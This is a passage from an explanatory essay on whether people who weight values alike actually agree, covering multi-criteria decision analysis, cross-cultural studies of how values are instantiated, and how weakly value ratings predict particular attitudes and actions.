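*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports how far participants in these experiments adjusted their weights to the range, on an index from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The index was 0.12 for importance judgements, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off judgements. It averaged 0.34 in each of two other studies in Monat's review.

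Baron describes the same insensitivity in a study of road safety. People were willing to pay only about 20 per cent more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. He also quotes the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who called neglecting the range "the most common critical mistake".

Monat shows how the mistake can change a decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The analyst rescales each category so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, then gets 7 points for being $200 cheaper than the most expensive, an Accord, which gets only 3 points for being best on everything else. When the weights are properly adjusted to the ranges, price gets a weight of about 0.18, and the Accord wins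 by 8.2 to 1.8.

Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, found the same flaw in a real company's statement of its goals. In 1972, Woodward-Clyde, a group of engineering consultancies, had divided weights among twelve objectives without explicitly considering how far each could vary. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms, then worked out Nair's trade-offs between pairs of objectives. For instance, Nair judged that raising retained earnings from zero to 3 per cent of fees was worth as much as raising retirement plan growth from its worst level to its best.

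The company also revised its views within a category. It had set its ideal level of staff training at 2.25, on a scale where a bachelor's degree counts as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3. On reflection, that seemed too high, and Nair lowered it to 2.1, a change that a weight on training would not show.

Monat's own remedy is to keep people's importance weights and change the scales. Each category would run from the worst to the best level that the decision maker has experienced or can imagine, regardless of the options available. The weights would then hold from one choice to the next, as Schwartz's ratings are meant to. But the remedy assumes that people have a suitable range in mind, and *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Ana's idea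 of the greatest possible achievement may also be quite unlike Ben's, so their equal weights may again cover different amounts of achievement.

### Whether preferences divide into categories at all

The additive model adds up a score for each category, which makes sense only if a person's preferences are separable, or mutually preferentially independent. This means that the trade-offs the person makes among any group of categories don't depend on the levels of the remaining ones. If Ana's preferences are separable, the amount of pleasure she would give up for a given achievement is the same whether the option is just or unjust. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the central theorem: with three or more categories, and under some technical conditions, an additive function can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences are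 separable.

Morton gives a simple case where separability fails. A house buyer wants a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. The pool has no fixed number of points because its value depends on whether there is a park. Morton solves this by replacing both with one broader category, access to exercise.

Fairness caused this problem at Woodward-Clyde. At one point the analysts split pay rises into three categories, for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. The amount of the firm's earnings that it seemed reasonable to give up for the candidates' rises depended on how much the other groups were getting. If the other groups got large rises, it seemed worth paying more to bring the candidates up to a comparable level. Keeney and Nair went back to a single category for base pay and trusted the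 committee to consider fairness when scoring it.

Both repairs merge categories, which makes it harder to compare people's values. Two directors could give base pay the same weight even though one wants the money to go to senior staff and the other to juniors. Merging makes the weights legitimate by moving this disagreement inside a category, where the weights don't show it.

Justice is likely to cause this trouble in any list of values, because it often concerns how the other goods are distributed or obtained. Many people think a torturer's enjoyment of torture adds nothing good. For them, a pleasure's worth can depend on whether it came from cruelty, so no fixed weight on pleasure fits both the torturer's enjoyment and a child's at the seaside.

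A weighted sum can sometimes represent preferences that seem to rule it out. For example, the worth of a stretch of life is often taken to be its length multiplied by its quality. Smith and Dyer point out that taking logarithms turns a product into a sum that ranks the options in the same order, as long as no factor is zero. Morton argues that a weighted sum can't be right here because even perfect health is worth nothing if it lasts no time, but this objection holds only when a factor is zero.

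The logarithms do change what the scores mean. In Smith and Dyer's example, the value of a life is its quality multiplied by the square root of its length and by a function of how much the person consumes. A person with these preferences would naturally say that 0.6 is the quality of life halfway between 0.2 and 1. But the additive version requires the answer 0.45, and adding scores based on the natural answers can rank the options wrongly. So even when someone's preferences are separable, the scores that seem obvious to them may not be the right ones to add.

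A decision analyst can keep restructuring a client's categories until a weighted sum fits the client's preferences. The preface to Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1993) calls its approach prescriptive, meaning it is intended to help people think hard about real problems rather than to describe how most people choose. Someone who uses the same sum to describe what people value can't keep restructuring the categories to make it fit, because if respondents' preferences aren't separable, the weights don't describe those preferences.

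### Constraints and taboos

Some people hold values they won't trade away, because no gain elsewhere would make up for the loss. Daniel, a fictional example, will not work on the Sabbath for any salary.

A heavy weight can lead to the same choices as such a rule in some cases. Suppose Daniel gives keeping the Sabbath a weight of 0.9 and salary a weight of 0.1. Working on the Sabbath lowers a job's value to him by 0.9, and no salary in the range can raise it by more than 0.1, so he always refuses. Now suppose another job pays the top salary instead of the lowest, but carries a one-in-ten chance that he will have to work on the Sabbath. If he discounts the loss by its probability, the expected loss is 0.09 and the gain from salary is 0.1, so he should accept. If he still refuses, and would refuse even at one chance in a thousand, the weight doesn't correctly describe his preference.

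The Archimedean axiom, one of the technical conditions behind the additive model, excludes absolute priorities. Roughly, it requires that enough small gains in one category can make up for any loss in another. A person who always puts the Sabbath first and uses salary only to break ties violates it.

Daniel may be better described as using a filter. He rules out every job that involves Sabbath work, then weighs up the rest. The remaining jobs all let him keep the Sabbath equally well, so the category has no swing and gets no weight. Morton notes that an objective that doesn't distinguish between the options gets no criterion, however important it is. The most important rule in Daniel's life could therefore be missing from his trade-off weights, even though he would rate it highest on a questionnaire. An atheist colleague could have the same weights as Daniel and make the same choices for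 years, and their choices would differ once both were offered a Saturday shift.

Other constraints concern who does something, not how much of it happens. A pacifist may refuse to kill one person even to stop somebody else from killing two. A category that scored options by how few killings they led to would score killing the one person higher. The model can fit the pacifist only if the category is about not killing anyone oneself. That is a different value from wanting fewer killings, though both would probably appear on a short list as "respect for life".

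People sometimes call a value an absolute constraint when it isn't one. A man who says that no amount of money is worth a human life may still drive across town for cheaper petrol, which puts lives at a small risk for a small saving. His behaviour fits quite well with a heavy but finite weight on human life. People's choices about small risks are better evidence of whether they hold a value as a constraint than what they say about it, which is poor evidence.

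### Goods that may have no common scale

The additive model gives every option a number, so of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The argument starts from cases like a choice between a career in music and one in law. Suppose someone has thought hard about both and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, adding $500 a year to the lawyer's salary would make law better. But to most people law still wouldn't seem better with the extra $500, so the careers weren't equally good.

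Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared at all. Chang disagrees, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from the hopeless one to Michelangelo, and it would be odd if one small improvement along the way made comparison with Mozart impossible. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative.

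A defender of the additive model can answer that the person choosing a career doesn't know their own weights precisely. That is plausible for careers, which are hard to foresee, but less plausible for another of Chang's cases, in which someone tastes coffee and tea and judges which tastes better to them. The taster seems to have nothing more to find out, yet a slightly more fragrant tea might still not taste better than the coffee.

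The model can accommodate much of this if each weight is a range instead of a number. Suppose music scores 0.8 on pleasure and 0.3 on security, law scores 0.3 and 0.8, and someone's weight on pleasure ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on security. When the weight on pleasure is 0.6, music wins by 0.60 to 0.50, and when it is 0.4, law wins by the same margin, so neither career is better across the whole range. If law's security score rises to 0.85, music still wins by 0.60 to 0.52 when the weight on pleasure is 0.6. This reproduces the judgement that a small improvement to one career doesn't make it better than the other, though it doesn't show whether the two are on a par or can't be compared.

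If weights are ranges, equal weights settle even less. Two people could share the same ranges and agree on how each career scores, yet one could become a musician and the other a lawyer without either making a mistake.

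## Do people who endorse the same value have the same things in mind?

When two people weight the categories alike, how much they agree depends on how similar their views are within each category. Importance ratings don't measure this similarity, so some psychologists have tried to assess it by asking people what they think of when they call a value important.

They build on the work of Gregory Maio, a social psychologist who describes people's mental representations of values on three levels. The system level contains the relations between values, such as the opposition between power and universalism in Schwartz's circle. The next level contains single abstract values, such as equality, and the importance a person gives each one. The lowest level contains instantiations, the concrete situations, issues and actions that a person links to a value. For example, many people link recycling to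 protecting the environment. Schwartz's survey covers the two upper levels but not instantiations. Ines and Karl could match on both upper levels and still think of different things when they read the word "justice".

Some examples of a value are more typical than others, as with any category. Most people know that a penguin is a bird, but few would name it if asked for an example of one. Similarly, a person may never think of a particular example of equality but accept it at once when someone else mentions it. How much people seem to share can therefore differ considerably depending on whether they are asked to give examples or to recognise them.

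### Examples from Brazil, India and Wales

In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe typical situations in which a value is important, including who is there and what they do. The researchers chose 23 of Schwartz's values because they expected the examples to vary. Each person wrote about four values, so each value had roughly 35 respondents per country.

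The researchers then looked for examples that at least half of a country's respondents had named. They found seven in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India. For 12 of the 23 values, no country had an example that at least half of its respondents named.

| Value | Named by at least half in Brazil | Named by at least half in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Time with friends (58%), time with family (50%) | Time with friends (68%), time with family (54%) |
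| Protecting the environment | Putting rubbish in the bin (62%) | – |
| Equality | Equal opportunities for all (56%) | – |
| Family security | Supporting parents (53%) | – |
| Obedience | Obeying parents (64%) | – |
| Helpfulness | Work (50%) | – |
| Creativity | – | Making art (57%) |
| A varied life | – | Doing varied things at work (54%) |
| Ambition | – | Work (82%) |
| Self-discipline | – | Work (51%) |
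| Honesty | – | Relationships (58%) |

Only two examples differed between countries by 50 percentage points or more. Among Brazilians, 62 per cent named putting rubbish in the bin, compared with 3 per cent of Indians, and 57 per cent of Britons named art, compared with 6 per cent of Indians. Language may account for part of both differences, because the Indian participants answered in English, which was not the first language of most of them. The researchers struggled to interpret many of the Indian answers and left India out of their next study. No example differed by that much between Brazil and the UK, but the threshold was hard to meet, because at least half of one country's respondents had to name the example.

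Many of the smaller differences follow from local circumstances. Brazilians mentioned electric fences under family security and competitive entrance exams under success, and Indians mentioned caste under equality. Brazilians from the dry north-east named saving water as a way to protect the environment more often than people in rainy Wales did. The Indian participants hardly mentioned it, though saving water is part of their daily life. Perhaps they took it for granted, or saw it as a necessity that has little to do with the environment.

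A few answers suggest that people understood the value itself differently. Brazilians tended to read social power as social responsibility, and their examples of wealth were often about a good family life. This difference is bigger than the one between rubbish bins and recycling, because someone who rates "social power" highly as a form of responsibility may not want to control anybody.

Overall, though, examples varied more within countries than between them. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, put a number on this variety by sorting the examples in the same dataset into types of situation. Their measure is

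$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of examples that fall under situation $i$. If two situations have half the examples each, $N$ is 2, and if one has 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, $N$ is only 1.22. For the human answers $N$ averaged 15.2, so the examples of a value were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 15 situations. The sum in the formula is also the chance that two examples picked at random are of the same type, which for a typical value is about 1 in 15.

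Lists like these would differ even if everyone meant the same thing by a value, so the differences alone don't show that people mean very different things by it. Suppose everyone knew and accepted the same 15 examples of a value, all equally familiar, and each person wrote down three at random. Each example would appear on only 20 per cent of the lists, and two people's lists would have no examples in common about 48 per cent of the time.

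People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In earlier British research, respondents often mentioned women and Black people in connection with equality. The British participants in the 2018 study mentioned neither group, but they probably still thought equality applied to both.

### Recognising other people's examples

Hanel and colleagues gave 677 students in Brazil and the UK a matching task to find out whether people accept examples of values that they didn't think of themselves. The task used 138 examples, six for each value, though the British participants saw only 137. Some examples had been common in one country, some in both, and the researchers had made up the rest. For each example, participants chose which of six listed values it promotes most, or answered "don't know". The researchers counted a match only if significantly more people chose the intended value than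 the runner-up, so 20 votes against 12 would not have been enough.

Brazilians matched 94 of the examples to the intended value, and Britons matched 110. Both groups picked the intended value for 86 of the 137 examples they had in common. Britons recognised the examples that came mainly from Brazil about as well as Brazilians did (37 of 56, compared with 37 of 57). Brazilians recognised 34 of the 46 mainly British examples and Britons recognised 45, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

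For five examples, the two countries disagreed by at least 50 percentage points about which value was at stake. Four of them had a clear favourite in each country:

| Example | Brazilian majority | British majority |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Pleasure (84%) | Freedom (75%) |
| Living your own life, not following the crowd | Self-discipline (84%) | Freedom (83%) |
| A good work-life balance | Success (73%) | A varied life (79%) |
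| Customer service | Social justice (61%) | Helpfulness (83%) |

The fifth was being able to buy organic food, which 61 per cent of Britons but only 6 per cent of Brazilians linked to wealth.

These exceptions are the reverse of Ines and Karl's case. A Brazilian and a Briton might book the same trip and enjoy it equally, but one would explain it as pleasure and the other as freedom. If they then rated those two values, their profiles could differ even though they want the same thing.

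The matching task was fairly easy because five of the six values on each list were chosen at random. A person could see that saving water is more related to protecting the environment than to obedience or daring, yet not consider it an important way to protect the environment. The result is still evidence against the idea that people in the two countries attach unrelated meanings to the same words.

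*Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil judged how similar values are in meaning, not how important they are. In one study, 109 students rated all 120 possible pairs of 16 values from 0 (completely different) to 100 (extremely similar). The researchers' maps of such judgements broadly resembled Schwartz's circle. People therefore seem to share a rough sense of how abstract values relate to one another, but they can still disagree about what those values mean in particular cases. Ines and Karl can agree that justice is closer to equality than to wealth and still disagree about what a just tax would be.

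### Examples and preferences

People may name one example of a value but prefer another. A woman asked about protecting the environment may name recycling because her council sends her leaflets about it, and still think that a carbon tax would do far more good.

Two people can also give the same example but want opposite things. If Ines and Karl had taken part in the first study, both might have named inheritance tax as a situation where justice matters. The researchers asked for situations where a value is important and counted how often each came up, so the two answers would have looked like agreement.

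In other cases, people who think of different examples of a value may have much the same preferences but live in different places. Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, asked students and other adults about specific actions as well as values. Brazilians rated protecting the environment 5.4 on average, while two British samples rated it 3.7 and 4.3. Yet Brazilians' intention to recycle in the next day or so averaged only 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 6.4 for Britons. Brazilians rated recycling 6.8 for how good it is, slightly above the British 6.6, but felt they had less control over whether they recycled. Hanel cites recycling rates of about 1 per cent in Brazil and 28 per cent in the UK.

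Opinions of electric fences differed more. Brazilians rated installing one around their house 5.5 out of 7, and Britons rated it 2.8, though both groups rated family security highly. Most of the Brazilians lived in or near João Pessoa, a city with far more homicides than any in the UK. A Welsh student who moved to João Pessoa might soon want a fence without caring any more about family security.

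### Equality between whom?

Local circumstances don't so easily explain views on equality in Turkey and the rest of Europe. Hanel analysed the fourth round of the European Social Survey, which covered more than 56,700 people in 31 countries. It asked how much respondents resembled someone who thinks it important that people are treated equally and have equal opportunities. On a scale from 1 (very much) to 6 (not at all), the averages were practically the same, at 2.06 in Turkey and 2.10 in the other 30 countries.

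The survey also asked whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). The Turkish average was 2.20, close to "agree", and the average elsewhere was 3.61, leaning toward disagreement. Turkish respondents also agreed more that a woman should be prepared to cut down on paid work for her family, with an average of 2.14, compared with 2.86 elsewhere.

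Hanel's explanation is that many people in Turkey don't see equality between men and women as a kind of equality, or have a different idea of what it requires. They may think, for example, that men and women have different duties and that treating them equally means respecting those duties. In support, he notes that people who valued equality more were slightly more likely to agree with the two statements about women in Turkey, but slightly less likely to elsewhere.

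The correlations were 0.11 and 0.13 in Turkey and −0.01 and −0.06 elsewhere, which is too small to support much of a conclusion. In both places, valuing equality barely predicts a person's answers to these questions. The small positive correlations in Turkey could also come from a habit of agreeing with any statement in a survey.

The gap between the averages is much larger, but it has another possible explanation. Turkish respondents could have the same idea of equality as other Europeans and give more weight to tradition or family where these conflict with it. The statement about paid work mentions the family. The survey does show that people can rate equality the same and hold very different views of how to treat women. To find out whether they differ in what they mean by equality or in how they weight other values, researchers would have to ask whether they consider the treatment equal,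 or unequal but justified.

People may not think of equality at the time, even if they have no doubt that it applies to the case. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009), in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, ran four experiments on this. In the first two, some participants considered discrimination against women at work, a typical violation of equality, and others considered discrimination against left-handed people, an atypical one. A control group was only reminded of the value. Nearly all participants in a pilot study had judged both kinds of discrimination highly unacceptable, so the examples differed in familiarity but hardly at all in whether people thought them wrong.

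Participants then divided points between their own team and an opposing one, in what they believed was an unrelated task. Those who had considered discrimination against women divided the points more equally than the others, although the teams had nothing to do with sex or handedness. The experimenters found no sign that the typical example had made equality more important to these participants. It seems instead to have made them quicker to notice that equality applied to the new situation.

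The same value, held with the same importance, can lead to different behaviour depending on which example of it a person has just been thinking about, so a single disagreement is hard to interpret. If two people who both value equality divide something differently on one occasion, they may have different ideas of equality, or it may have occurred to only one of them that equality was at issue.

### Fairness and authority

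Moral foundations theory, a psychological theory, sorts what people base their moral judgements on into another short list of categories. Its original questionnaire gave a single score for fairness. The 2023 revision splits fairness into equality (people being treated the same or ending up the same) and proportionality (people getting what they deserve for what they contribute). On the original questionnaire, someone who cares a lot about equal outcomes and little about merit could have received the same fairness score as someone with the opposite priorities.

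The split helps with Ines, whose case for inheritance tax is about equality, but it helps less with Karl. He thinks people may pass on what they earned, which sounds like proportionality, but the heirs did nothing to earn the money. His view is about what owners are entitled to do with their property, which neither of the new categories covers. Philosophers have several more accounts of justice, so two categories are unlikely to be enough.

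The examples people have in mind can also affect how they rate a value. American conservatives usually express more support for obeying authority than liberals do, but this may not mean that they value obedience itself more. Frimer and colleagues (2014) found that the difference depends on who the authority is. Conservatives were more favourable to obeying authorities they associate with their own side, such as military officers, and liberals were more favourable to obeying environmentalists. The two groups hardly differed over a politically neutral authority such as an office manager.

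If "authority" makes most people think of officers and priests, a liberal and a conservative may rate it differently even if they have the same attitude to obedience in general. Different ratings can therefore exaggerate how much people disagree, and people who give the same rating may still disagree.

### Beliefs that connect a value to an action

People who value nature can't use that value to judge electric cars until they have some belief about how the cars affect the environment. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, call such beliefs value-instantiating beliefs and argue that they determine whether a value counts for or against an action. If a woman who cares about nature thinks that electric cars harm it, her concern gives her a reason to dislike them.

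In an online experiment, 1,724 people, mostly Americans, rated their values and then read stories about three choices: whether to hire an immigrant for an IT job, whether to share a ride with a stranger, and whether to enrol in a training course. Each participant read one of three versions of each story. In one version of the hiring story, the applicant had suffered discrimination, and in another, a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. The third, neutral version mentioned neither.

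The more people valued equality and justice, the more they favoured hiring the applicant who had suffered discrimination. Each extra point of importance went with a rise of 0.46 on a seven-point scale of attitudes to hiring him, but with a fall of 0.32 when the story mentioned harassment. Personal safety showed a similar reversal. People who valued it more were more favourable to the ride if the driver sounded careful, and less favourable if he seemed to have come from a party. They were also less favourable in the neutral version, presumably because they already thought riding with strangers was unsafe. The reversal was weakest for the training course, where the value was obeying rules.

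The experiment shows that a value can move people in opposite directions, even when they give it the same weight, because they believe different things about the case. It doesn't show that they had different ideas of justice or safety. The versions gave them different facts, and a person with one fixed idea of justice could reasonably react differently to a victim of discrimination and an alleged harasser.

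Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that whole groups differ in this way. For instance, most people may believe vaccines protect their health, while opponents believe vaccines endanger it. Among the opponents, those who care most about their safety would then be the most hostile to vaccines. This is plausible, but the experiment changed what individuals read and didn't compare groups with different beliefs.

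### Values in other people's words and in generated pictures

Researchers can also show people a text and ask which values it expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans read posts from the social media site X and rate from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list. The readers first learned the definitions and passed a short test. They rated 5,211 posts, with a median of six readers per post.

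One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Readers agreed that it strongly expressed concern for equality and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what you can tell from looking at people, while others saw little or no humility in it.

Overall agreement was low. Two readers' ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of 0.20, where 1 would mean that they put the 19 values in the same order. This figure overstates the disagreement, because most posts express few values and so most ratings are 0. If two readers each see one value, but different ones, their correlation is about −0.05 even though they agree that 17 values are absent. If neither reader sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out of the average.

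On average, a reader's rating was 1.1 points away from the mean of the other readers' ratings. The gap was largest for caring and humility, at 1.6 points each, and smallest for personal safety, at 0.4, perhaps because few posts related to safety.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. Epstein and colleagues trained a language model to predict the readers' consensus, and its predictions correlated with individual readers' ratings at 0.29. When they adjusted the predictions for each reader using that reader's answers to 25 other questions about values in posts, the correlation rose to 0.33. Those answers wouldn't have helped if readers had differed only through carelessness. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal safety, how much readers held a value themselves also helped predict whether they would see it in a post, which may mean that people project their own values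 onto what they read. It's harder to say exactly what the readers disagreed about, because two people who differ over humility in the disability post may have different ideas of humility or may have understood the post differently.

Image generators, like the participants in the 2018 study, are given a value and produce an example of it, and each picture shows one concrete scene. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues used four such systems to produce 28,000 images from short prompts such as "a successful person". For success, 63 per cent of the images showed a man in a suit at a desk in an office. People in the 2018 study had also associated success with sport and exams. The systems averaged about 3.5 on the same measure of variety that gave 15.2 for the human examples.

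The comparison is rough because the people listed situations in which a value matters, while the systems produced pictures of a person who has it. The prompts also favoured pictures of someone alone, although most images still showed one person when the researchers asked for "an image representing success" instead. A student who thinks of success as passing an entrance exam would still find little of that in those pictures, even though she and the man at the desk both count as successful.

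## How well do category weights predict particular judgements and actions?

Two people who think of different examples of a value may still behave alike in some ways because both rate it highly. If so, category weights should help predict what people do. Ponizovskiy and colleagues call personal values reliable predictors of attitudes and behaviour across situations, even though their experiment showed how much beliefs can change a value's effect. The evidence supports this claim much better for general patterns of behaviour than for single choices.

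### Acts that express a value

Researchers usually choose acts that should each express one value, such as paying the full fare when one could get away with not paying, which should express obeying rules. Participants rate their values and report how often they do these acts. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list correlated more strongly with the acts chosen to express them than with the acts for any other value. Personal safety and caring each correlated most strongly with the acts for a neighbouring value on the circle.

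Most acts involve more than one value. Schwartz and several colleagues studied 1,857 people in four countries and concluded that values on one side of the circle encourage an act while those on the opposite side inhibit it. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues found the same pattern in acts that nobody had picked for their link to values, in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019). They asked 703 Poles how often in the past year they had done each of 209 things, from washing dishes to going to a casino. People who prioritized tradition tended to pray more (a correlation of 0.34), and people who prioritized pleasure tended to pray less (−0.22). People who got drunk more often tended to value pleasure more (0.26) and obedience to rules less (−0.19).

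Some of the negative correlations are partly a result of how the scores were calculated. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their score on each value, so anyone who rates tradition far above everything else automatically gets lower scores on the other values.

Most of the correlations were weak. Concern for equality and justice correlated at only 0.05 with giving to charity and 0.07 with volunteering. When the researchers added up the ten acts most closely related to each value, the totals had correlations of 0.25 to 0.45 with the values, with a mean of 0.32.

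### Why totals are easier to predict than single acts

Whether someone picks up litter today depends on whether there is any, whether they are in a hurry and who is watching. These influences vary from one act to the next, so they partly cancel out when many acts are added together. A value may have only a small influence on each act, but that influence is always in the same direction and therefore accumulates.

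Suppose a value correlates at $r$ with each of $n$ acts, and the acts correlate at $c$ with one another. The value's correlation with the total is then

$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)c}}$$

If $r$ is 0.15 and $c$ is 0.1, the correlation is 0.15 for one act, 0.34 for the total of ten and 0.45 for the total of a hundred. If ratings and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a researcher who uses people's ratings to guess whether they do something more or less than average will be right about 55 per cent of the time for one act, 61 per cent for ten and 65 per cent for a hundred.

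The 0.32 that Skimina and colleagues report is probably too high, because they chose the ten acts using the same people on whom they then tested the total. Among 209 acts, some will correlate with a value by chance. Even if the acts were unrelated to values and to one another, the total of the ten that correlated best with a value would correlate with it at about 0.28. Everyday acts are related to one another, which lowers that figure, and the strongest single correlations are too large to be due to chance. But a fair estimate would require testing the total on a second group of people.

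A total also doesn't show which particular things a person does. In the Polish data, valuing nature correlated at 0.21 with composting and 0.10 with picking up litter. So a woman who cares a lot about nature will probably do more for the environment over a year than most people, but it is hard to guess which things she will do.

### Political opinions from two broad values

Political scientists often explain opinions with narrow political values, such as beliefs about limited government or the morality of war. In *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and U.S. Public Opinion*, Goren, Schoen and colleagues count at least 20 of these values and argue that two of Schwartz's four broad groups can explain much of what they explain. The two groups are self-transcendence (concern for others) and conservation (preserving order and tradition).

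The data came from a 2011 survey of 1,200 American adults and the 2012 General Social Survey, a large national survey. Twelve analyses across the two surveys covered whether people call themselves liberal or conservative and their opinions on the economy, race, cultural issues, civil liberties and foreign policy. Self-transcendence and conservation each predicted opinion in 11 of the 12. On a scale from 0 to 100, people at the 95th percentile on self-transcendence were on average 13 points more liberal than people at the 5th. People at the 95th percentile on conservation were on average 20 points more conservative than people at the 5th, and 37 points more conservative on cultural issues such as abortion and gay rights in the 2011 survey. The more self-centred values predicted opinion less often, self-enhancement in only two analyses and openness to change in only three.

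These results are impressive because the questionnaire barely mentions politics and the researchers held party allegiance constant. Holding it constant may even understate the effect of values, since they probably influence which party people support. One self-transcendence item, on equal treatment and equal opportunities, resembles a political question. Without it, self-transcendence still predicted opinion in four of the six analyses of the General Social Survey.

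But the gaps are average differences between people at opposite ends of a scale, and most of the opinion measures combine several questions, which improves prediction just as adding up acts does. If Ines and Karl had the same scores, party, age and so on, the model would predict the same view of inheritance tax for both and be wrong about at least one of them.

The link between values and attitudes also varies from place to place. Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which the context people live in affected the link. According to Hanel, Foad and Maio's 2021 review, *Attitudes and Values*, the meta-analysis found that the link tended to be stronger in countries where people follow social norms less closely, perhaps because they are freer to act on their values.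 Researchers often assume that values shape attitudes, which then shape behaviour, but Hanel, Foad and Maio knew of no study that had tested the whole chain on observed behaviour instead of people's own reports.

### Ranking values in concrete situations

Skimina and colleagues distinguish a value trait, which is how important a value is to someone in general, from a value state, which is how important it is to them during a particular act. Someone who values kindness highly is quicker to respond when a situation calls for kindness, but isn't kind on every occasion. If value states mostly followed value traits, a questionnaire on value traits would show fairly well what matters to a person in a given situation.

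*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a dataset called Re³Culture. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. They then chose questions about concrete situations, such as whether to accept exam notes from a classmate who expects a favour in return. For each question they selected and ranked the values that mattered to the answer and wrote a response. They did this once from their own point of view and once according to what they thought their community expects.

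A language model, GPT-5.4, assigned each selected value to one of Schwartz's ten categories. The researchers gave the top-ranked value a score of 2 and the other selected values a score of 1, then checked whether pairs of categories had the same order in the person's questionnaire. Suppose someone's questionnaire ranks benevolence above self-direction and self-direction above conformity, but in one situation they select all three and put conformity first. The questionnaire then has the wrong order for two pairs, conformity with benevolence and conformity with self-direction. The pair of benevolence and self-direction doesn't count, because both have a score of 1.

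People's own questionnaire answers predicted the right order about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the bell-curve calculation above, a correlation of about 0.09 would produce the same success rate, so the result is in line with the weak correlations for single acts in Poland. People's own profiles predicted better than those of participants with very different priorities, but some of that advantage may come from the ranking that most people share, because a profile very different from a person's own is often unusual in general.

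The order of values also changed with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, conformity made up 20 per cent of the total emphasis and self-direction 15 per cent. On personal life choices, self-direction made up 36 per cent and conformity 12 per cent. People in the same country who answered questions on different topics differed more in their priorities than people in different countries who answered questions on the same topic.

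This reversal can happen even if people's underlying weights stay the same, because in the additive model a category's effect on a decision also depends on how much the options differ in it. Suppose a man gives self-direction a weight of 0.6 and conformity 0.4. If two careers differ by 0.8 on self-direction and 0.2 on conformity, self-direction contributes 0.48 to the decision and conformity 0.08. If two responses to a parking rule differ by 0.2 on self-direction and 0.8 on conformity, self-direction contributes 0.12 and conformity 0.32. He would reasonably rank self-direction first for the careers and conformity first for the parking rule. To predict his rankings, a researcher would need to know both his weights and how much the options differ in each category.

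Several features of the design probably make the questionnaire look worse than it is:

- It has only about two items for each value, so its scores are noisy.
- The language model had to put each value in a single category, although "caring for one's parents" could be benevolence, tradition or conformity. Random mistakes of this kind pull the success rate towards 50 per cent.
- People ranked only the values they had already selected. If a woman who cares little about tradition never selects it, her questionnaire has predicted something correctly, but the test gives it no credit.

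The choice of situations, by contrast, should have suited the questionnaire. The researchers used a language model to keep only questions on which different priorities could plausibly lead to different answers, and participants then picked the ones they found important, realistic and distinctive of their culture. Personal priorities should matter most when the situation leaves the answer open. A better test would probably give a figure above 53 per cent, but general ratings seem unlikely ever to predict a person's priorities in a single case with much confidence.

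### The same answer from different values

It is also difficult to predict people's values from their answers. Yao and colleagues looked for pairs of participants who gave nearly the same answer but had ranked different values. Two people in Singapore considered whether neighbours should pressure residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should remain a personal choice. One had ranked educating people with facts first and using resources responsibly second. The other had ranked respect for people's freedom first and keeping participation voluntary second.

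The researchers present such pairs as illustrations and don't report how common they are. Another of their tests suggests that people's responses often don't make clear how they order their values. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each response fitted the values its writer had ranked, and 95 per cent did. When they swapped the top two values, 85 per cent still fitted. Only about 35 per cent had clearly reflected the original order.

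People's preferences between ready-made answers may reveal even less about their values. Yao and colleagues examined 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects in which people compared several chatbot replies and commented on the conversation. A language model classified 56 per cent of the comments as mentioning how helpful a reply was, and only 11 per cent as mentioning agreement with the person's values.

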